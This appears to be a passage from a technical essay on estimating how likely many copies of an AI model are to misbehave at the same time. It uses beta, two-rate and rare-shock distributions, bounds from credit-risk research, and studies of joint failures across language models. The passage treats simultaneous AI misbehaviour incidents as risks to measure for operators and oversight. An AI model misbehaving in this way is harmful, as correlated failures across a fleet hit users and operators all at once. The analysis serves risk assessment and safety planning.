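Beta(1, 99) is one of many mixing distributions with a mean rate of 1% and a ρ of 1/101, and choosing a different one can change the probability of a large simultaneous incident by several orders of magnitude.

### Three distributions with the same mean and correlation

One alternative to the beta distribution has only two rates, with p at 10% in a few dangerous contexts and at some lower value everywhere else. A distribution with one rate p₁ above the mean μ and one rate p₀ below it has variance (p₁ − μ)(μ − p₀). Here the mean has to be 1% and the variance 0.000098, so μ − p₀ is 0.000098/0.09, or 0.0011, and the lower rate is 0.89%. To give that mean, 1.2% of contexts must be dangerous.

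Another alternative is a rare common shock, in which all 100 copies misbehave in one context in 10,000 and p is 1/101 in every other context. This also has a mean of 1% and a ρ of 1/101.

| Incidents among 100 copies | Beta(1, 99) | Two rates | Rare shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| At least 5 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.0034 |
| At least 10 | 8.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.6 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
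| At least 20 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| All 100 | 2 × 10⁻⁵⁹ | about 10⁻¹⁰² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

The most dangerous distribution depends on the threshold. The beta is the most likely to produce five or more incidents, the two-rate distribution ten or more, and the rare shock twenty or more. A dangerous context in the two-rate model produces ten incidents on average, so slightly more than half of these contexts reach ten, but only one in 500 reaches twenty. In the shock model, reaching 100 incidents is almost as likely as reaching ten, because almost every count of ten or more is a count of 100.

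If each day has a new context, the chance of at least one day with ten or more incidents in a year is 26% under the beta distribution, 91% with two rates and 3.6% with the rare shock. All three cases have the same mean and design effect, but an operator deciding how many staff to keep on call would plan very differently for each.

### The worst case for a given mean and correlation

An analyst who doesn't want to assume any shape can use Cantelli's inequality, which limits how much of a distribution can lie far above its mean:

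P(p ≥ μ + a) ≤ Var(p) / [Var(p) + a²]

For contexts with p of 10% or more, a is 0.09, and the limit is 0.000098/(0.000098 + 0.0081), or 1.2%. The two-rate model reaches this limit, so it is the worst case for that threshold. Setting a to 0.99 gives the largest possible share of contexts in which every copy misbehaves, which is one in 10,000, and the shock model reaches it.

The mean alone allows up to 10% of contexts to have a p of 10% or more, since 10% of contexts at that rate would account for all the incidents. Knowing ρ therefore tightens the limit about eightfold. Knowing ρ helps less when clustering is strong. With ρ at 0.13, as in the 50-context data, Cantelli's inequality gives a limit of 14%, which is looser than the 10% from the mean alone.

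These limits apply to contexts, but an operator usually cares about counts. In *Severe Loss Probabilities in Portfolio Credit Risk Models*, Babbs and Johnson (1999) derived the equivalent limits for the number of borrowers who default together. They proved that if borrowers are independent once the state of the economy is fixed, the highest and lowest tail probabilities both come from distributions with only two rates. For 100 copies with a mean of 1% and a ρ of 1/101, the chance of ten or more incidents is therefore between 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ and 6.6 × 10⁻³. The two-rate model in the table is almost exactly at the top of this range. The lowest probability comes from a fleet in which about half of all contexts never produce an incident and the rest have a rate of about 2%. If copies can also influence one another, the upper limit rises to 2.2 × 10⁻².

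For ten or more incidents, the beta distribution gives 8.1 × 10⁻⁴, which is within a factor of ten of the upper limit. For twenty or more, the upper limit is about 1.6 × 10⁻³, over 4,000 times the beta distribution's figure. An analyst who relies on the beta distribution is therefore making a much stronger assumption at twenty incidents than at ten.

Babbs and Johnson found similar gaps for a portfolio of 1,000 loans with a default probability of 5% and a correlation of 7.66%. Three models that banks used gave a 0.04% to 0.11% chance of 500 or more defaults, but in the worst case the chance was 1.5%. They concluded that estimates of severe losses depend much more on the distribution the modeller assumes than on the default probability and correlation.

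Fontana, Luciano and Semeraro (2019), in *Model Risk in Credit Risk*, give such limits as a range, a useful format for reporting. They consider 100 borrowers, each with a 1.7% chance of default in a year and a correlation of 1/6, and ask how many defaults a lender would exceed in at most 1% of years. This number could be anywhere from 2 to 55, and the beta model gives 29. At a correlation of 1/2, the range is 1 to 93. These ranges include some artificial distributions that allow only three possible counts, so a plausible model will usually give an answer well inside them.

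### Why data rarely settle the choice

The number of runs per context limits what an evaluator can learn about the mixing distribution, however many contexts the study includes. With m runs, the chance of exactly y incidents is the average of C(m, y) p^y (1 − p)^(m−y) over contexts. Expanding this expression gives powers of p no higher than p^m, so the chance of each result depends only on the first m moments of the distribution, E[p], E[p²], ..., E[p^m]. Two distributions with the same first m moments therefore give every result the same chance.

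With two runs per context, evaluators could not distinguish the three models in the table however many contexts they tested, because all three models have the same E[p] and E[p²]. A third run would make this possible in principle, but they would need hundreds of thousands of contexts. All three runs would misbehave in about 6 contexts per million under the beta distribution, 13 with two rates and 101 with the rare shock. The chance of ten or more incidents among 100 copies depends on the 10th to the 100th moments, and even those that evaluators can estimate may be poorly measured. In the 50-context data, no context had more than five incidents, so the direct estimate of every moment above the fifth is zero.

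Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, formally proved this limitation. They measured the error of an estimated distribution by the average distance that probability would have to move, on the scale from 0 to 1, to turn the estimate into the true distribution. For any method with t runs per context, some distribution gives an expected error above 1/(4t), even with unlimited contexts. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, showed that maximum likelihood without an assumed shape comes within a constant factor of the best possible accuracy when contexts greatly outnumber runs per context. They also noted that many different distributions can fit the same data equally well. A fit without an assumed shape avoids forcing the data into a beta curve, but the software may return only one of these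 distributions, which can make the result look more certain than it is.

These results need care when incidents are rare. With 20 runs per context, the theorem's limit is 0.0125, but if the mean rate is 1%, guessing that p is zero everywhere gives an error of only 0.01. The distributions that make the limit hold must therefore have higher rates. The error measure is also a poor guide to the tail. An analyst who estimated the shock model perfectly except for missing the shock would have an error of only 0.0001 but would still get the chance of a large event badly wrong.

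More runs per context help distinguish the beta distribution from the two-rate model, but slowly. With 20 runs in each of 300 contexts, the data would typically be only about twice as probable under the true model as under the other. For the data to be 20 times as probable would typically take about 1,300 contexts at 20 runs each, or 26,000 runs.

The rare shock is a harder problem, because a study with 300 randomly chosen contexts has a 97% chance of missing it. If the study misses it, every sampled context has the same rate, so the analyst would probably estimate ρ at about zero and use the independence model. The estimated chance of ten or more incidents would then be about 7 × 10⁻⁸, which is 1,400 times too low. Comparing the three models at a fixed ρ therefore favors the analyst, because a sample without the shock wouldn't give the correct ρ. The study would need about 30,000 contexts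 to have a 95% chance of including a one-in-10,000 shock.

### Where matched models agree

Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, concluded that the exact shape of the mixing distribution matters little in practice once the default probability and correlation are fixed, and that estimating those two numbers is the harder task. They compared four mixing distributions, including the beta, the probit-normal and the logit-normal, with the same default probability and correlation. The four had very similar tails up to about the 99th percentile and diverged only beyond it, with the logit-normal giving the highest chance of extreme default rates.

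The same comparison works for 100 copies. A one-factor probit model with a mean of 1% and a ρ of 1/101 has a latent correlation of about 0.10.

| Incidents among 100 copies | Beta | Probit |
|---|---|---|
| At least 5 | 3.0% | 2.9% |
| At least 10 | 0.08% | 0.14% |
| At least 20 | 0.00004% | 0.0008% |

The models agree closely on the probability of five or more incidents, but differ by a factor of 1.7 for ten or more and about 22 for twenty or more. If an operator counts incidents daily, the count will exceed the 99th percentile three or four times a year. Agreement up to that percentile is enough to plan for ordinary bad days, but not for an event expected once in ten years.

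The result also covers only distributions with certain shapes. Frey and McNeil describe their four distributions as well-behaved and unimodal (single-peaked), whereas the two-rate and shock models have two separate peaks. Copies of an AI model could easily produce a second peak when a particular prompt or tool triggers misbehaviour, as one shared history did in the replays of the AISI incident.

A less regular model can change the result considerably. In another example, they simulated 400 borrowers whose hidden scores followed a t distribution, which makes extreme scores more likely to occur together than a normal distribution does. The 99th percentile was about 80 defaults, compared with about 58 for normal scores. Part of the difference comes from a higher correlation between defaults, because the comparison held the latent correlation fixed rather than ρ.

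Their simulations also support using the beta-binomial to estimate ρ, even when its shape is slightly wrong. For borrowers with a default probability of 1.1%, close to the 1% used here, estimates of ρ from 20 years of data were typically off by about 48% of the true value. The method of moments was off by around 60% when the true distribution was not a beta. Even the better method leaves ρ very uncertain, so an analyst needs to vary both ρ and the assumed shape.

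### All 67 models wrong at once

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested how well such models predict joint failures by real AI systems. The study gave the same mathematics questions to 67 language models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the 330 questions that every model attempted, or 5.2%. A one-factor model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that this would happen on 2.1% of questions. A full Gaussian copula, which gives each of the 2,211 pairs of language models its own latent correlation, predicted only 2.3%, so allowing for differences between pairs explained almost none of the gap between the predicted and observed rates.

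An earlier version of the analysis reported a 32-fold gap instead of about 2.5-fold because it used 0.53, the correlation between right-or-wrong outcomes, where it should have used the latent correlation, 0.78. With this lower value, the model predicted that all 67 would be wrong only 0.16% of the time. Most of the one-factor model's apparent failure therefore came from a mistake in fitting it.

Chen attributes the remaining gap to a common shock, meaning questions that every model gets wrong. If a fixed share of questions is like this, the chance that all models are wrong cannot fall below that share, however many models are added. Under a Gaussian copula with correlations below 1, that chance keeps falling towards zero as models are added. The measurements fit Chen's explanation, since the ratio of actual to predicted joint failures was 1.0 for pairs and rose steadily to 2.5 for all 67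 models. Pairwise correlations cannot identify such a shock, just as μ and ρ cannot distinguish the three models of 100 copies.

Seventeen events are too few for a precise estimate. The 95% interval for the rate runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, and the 90% interval for the ratio runs from 1.7 to 3.4. Faulty answer keys could also account for some of the 17, because a wrong key marks every model wrong. Chen had to correct one grading problem, in a program that had misjudged models with long answers. All models failed on 13 of 298 questions in a harder mathematics set, and all 18 models failed on 5 of 63 problems in a programming set. The one-factor model underestimated joint failure on both sets.

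Joint failure depended strongly on the form of the question. In a multiple-choice science test, at least one model correctly answered each of the 130 questions. When Chen removed the answer options from 79 of them, all the models tested failed on 10. A large group of models guessing among a few options will usually include at least one that guesses correctly. This may partly explain why Chen's results differ from those of Turkmen and colleagues, who found that a Gaussian copula captured real errors well. Their questions had only two possible answers, so guessing would make it rare for every model to fail. Most agent tasks are closer to open-ended questions, where Chen found the larger gap.

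The study measured wrong answers by different models, so its figure of 2.5 can't be used as a correction factor for misbehaviour by copies of one model. Copies are probably more alike, since in a separate test Chen measured an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated samples from one model and 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. These are correlations between mistakes on exam questions, and those for misbehaviour could be much lower. Chen's results are still good evidence that a smooth one-factor model can fit pairs well but underestimate the chance that everything fails together.

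### Fitting several models to the same data

The data seldom show which shape is correct, so an analyst should fit several and compare their predictions at the threshold that matters. The next table compares predictions for 100 copies in one context, using models fitted to the 50-context data described earlier.

| Model of the 50 contexts | Ten or more incidents | Fifty or more incidents |
|---|---|---|
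| Independence | 0.000008% | practically zero |
| Logit-normal with σ = 2 | 2% | 0.07% |
| Beta-binomial | 3.2% | 0.07% |
| Two-class mixture | 4.4% | less than one in a trillion |
| Zero-inflated binomial | about 6% | practically zero |

The four models with clustering agree to within a factor of about three on the probability of ten or more incidents. Uncertainty about ρ matters at least as much as the choice of model, since the beta-binomial estimate ranged from 0.8% to 5.7% across the 95% interval for ρ. An analyst could reasonably report a chance of a few percent. The probability of fifty or more incidents depends almost entirely on whether the model allows contexts worse than any in the sample, as the beta and logit-normal models do.

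More runs in the four contexts that already produced incidents would help test the two-class model's assumption that all dangerous contexts have the same rate. With 100 more runs in each, only 400 in total, the standard error of each estimated rate would be about four percentage points if the true rate is near 20%. If the two worst contexts had rates of 10% and 40%, the two-class model would be wrong. Similar rates would support it, though two contexts are too few to establish that all dangerous contexts have the same rate.

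### Checking predictions on large counts

A model can fit the whole data set well but predict large counts poorly, because most contexts have no incidents or one. The analyst should therefore fit the model to some contexts and check how well it predicts large counts in the others, keeping all the runs from each context together. If a bad context has runs in both the fitting data and the test data, the cause of its large count has already influenced the fit.

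The threshold for the check needs to be high enough to be relevant but low enough that some contexts reach it. Suppose an evaluator holds out 500 contexts with 100 runs in each. The three models with a mean of 1% and a ρ of 1/101 predict the following.

| Held-out contexts with | Beta(1, 99) | Two rates | Rare shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more incidents | 15 | 7 | 2 |
| Ten or more incidents | 0.4 | 3.3 | 0.05 |

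Counting contexts with five or more incidents would usually distinguish the beta model from the shock model. Observing no context with ten or more would be strong evidence against the two-rate model, under which that result has only a 4% chance. It would be little evidence against a rare shock, because 500 contexts would include no such shock 95% of the time. The check requires 50,000 runs, so an evaluator with a smaller budget should lower the threshold and treat anything above it as extrapolation.

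### Adding a shock and reporting a range

Held-out data cannot test for a shock that has never happened, so the analyst has to add one explicitly. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) provide theoretical support for this in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They prove that in their model of a fleet built on one foundation model, the shared model creates a minimum level of severe loss that adding more agents cannot reduce. The numbers in their examples are illustrative, and they call calibrating the model to real deployments the central open problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that agents sharing a base model or tools may fail together, but adds that evidence from deployed systems is limited. The analyst therefore cannot look up a suitable shock rate.

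The scenario should start from a specific cause. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for insuring AI agents, lists several ways many claims could arrive together. For example, a shared vulnerability could disrupt every agent within a short time, and a new model release could change the risk for many businesses through its new capabilities, even without a flaw. For each cause, the analyst should estimate how often it might happen, how many copies it would reach and what share of them would misbehave.

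Using several models doesn't necessarily remove the shock. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than their error rates would predict. The paper measures how differently 38 models produce text by testing how well their responses compress together. Under majority voting, groups of five models chosen to differ as much as possible on this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. This gives an operator using several models a reason to assume a smaller shock, but not to leave it out.

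It often helps to start from the decision and work back to the shock rate that would change it. Suppose an operator can accept fifty or more simultaneous incidents no more than once in ten years. The beta-binomial fit to the 50 contexts predicts such an event about once in four years, which is too often. The two-class fit is well within the limit, but it would exceed it if a shock affecting most copies happened more than once in ten years. To rule out shocks that frequent with 95% confidence, the operator would need about 30 years of daily records without one. Evidence about the system itself is more practical, such as proof that updates reach only a tenth of the copies at a time.

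A good report gives the range of answers and the assumption behind each end. In this example, an analyst could write that ten or more of 100 copies will misbehave together on roughly 1% to 6% of days, and that uncertainty about both ρ and the shape of the distribution widens the range. For fifty or more, the report should give separate answers instead of an average. The chance is about 0.07% a day if contexts can be much worse than those in the sample, practically zero if they cannot, and at least the assumed shock rate if a shared fault could affect most of the fleet. The analyst should also state how many contexts contained incidents (four here), so readers know how little data the estimates rest on.
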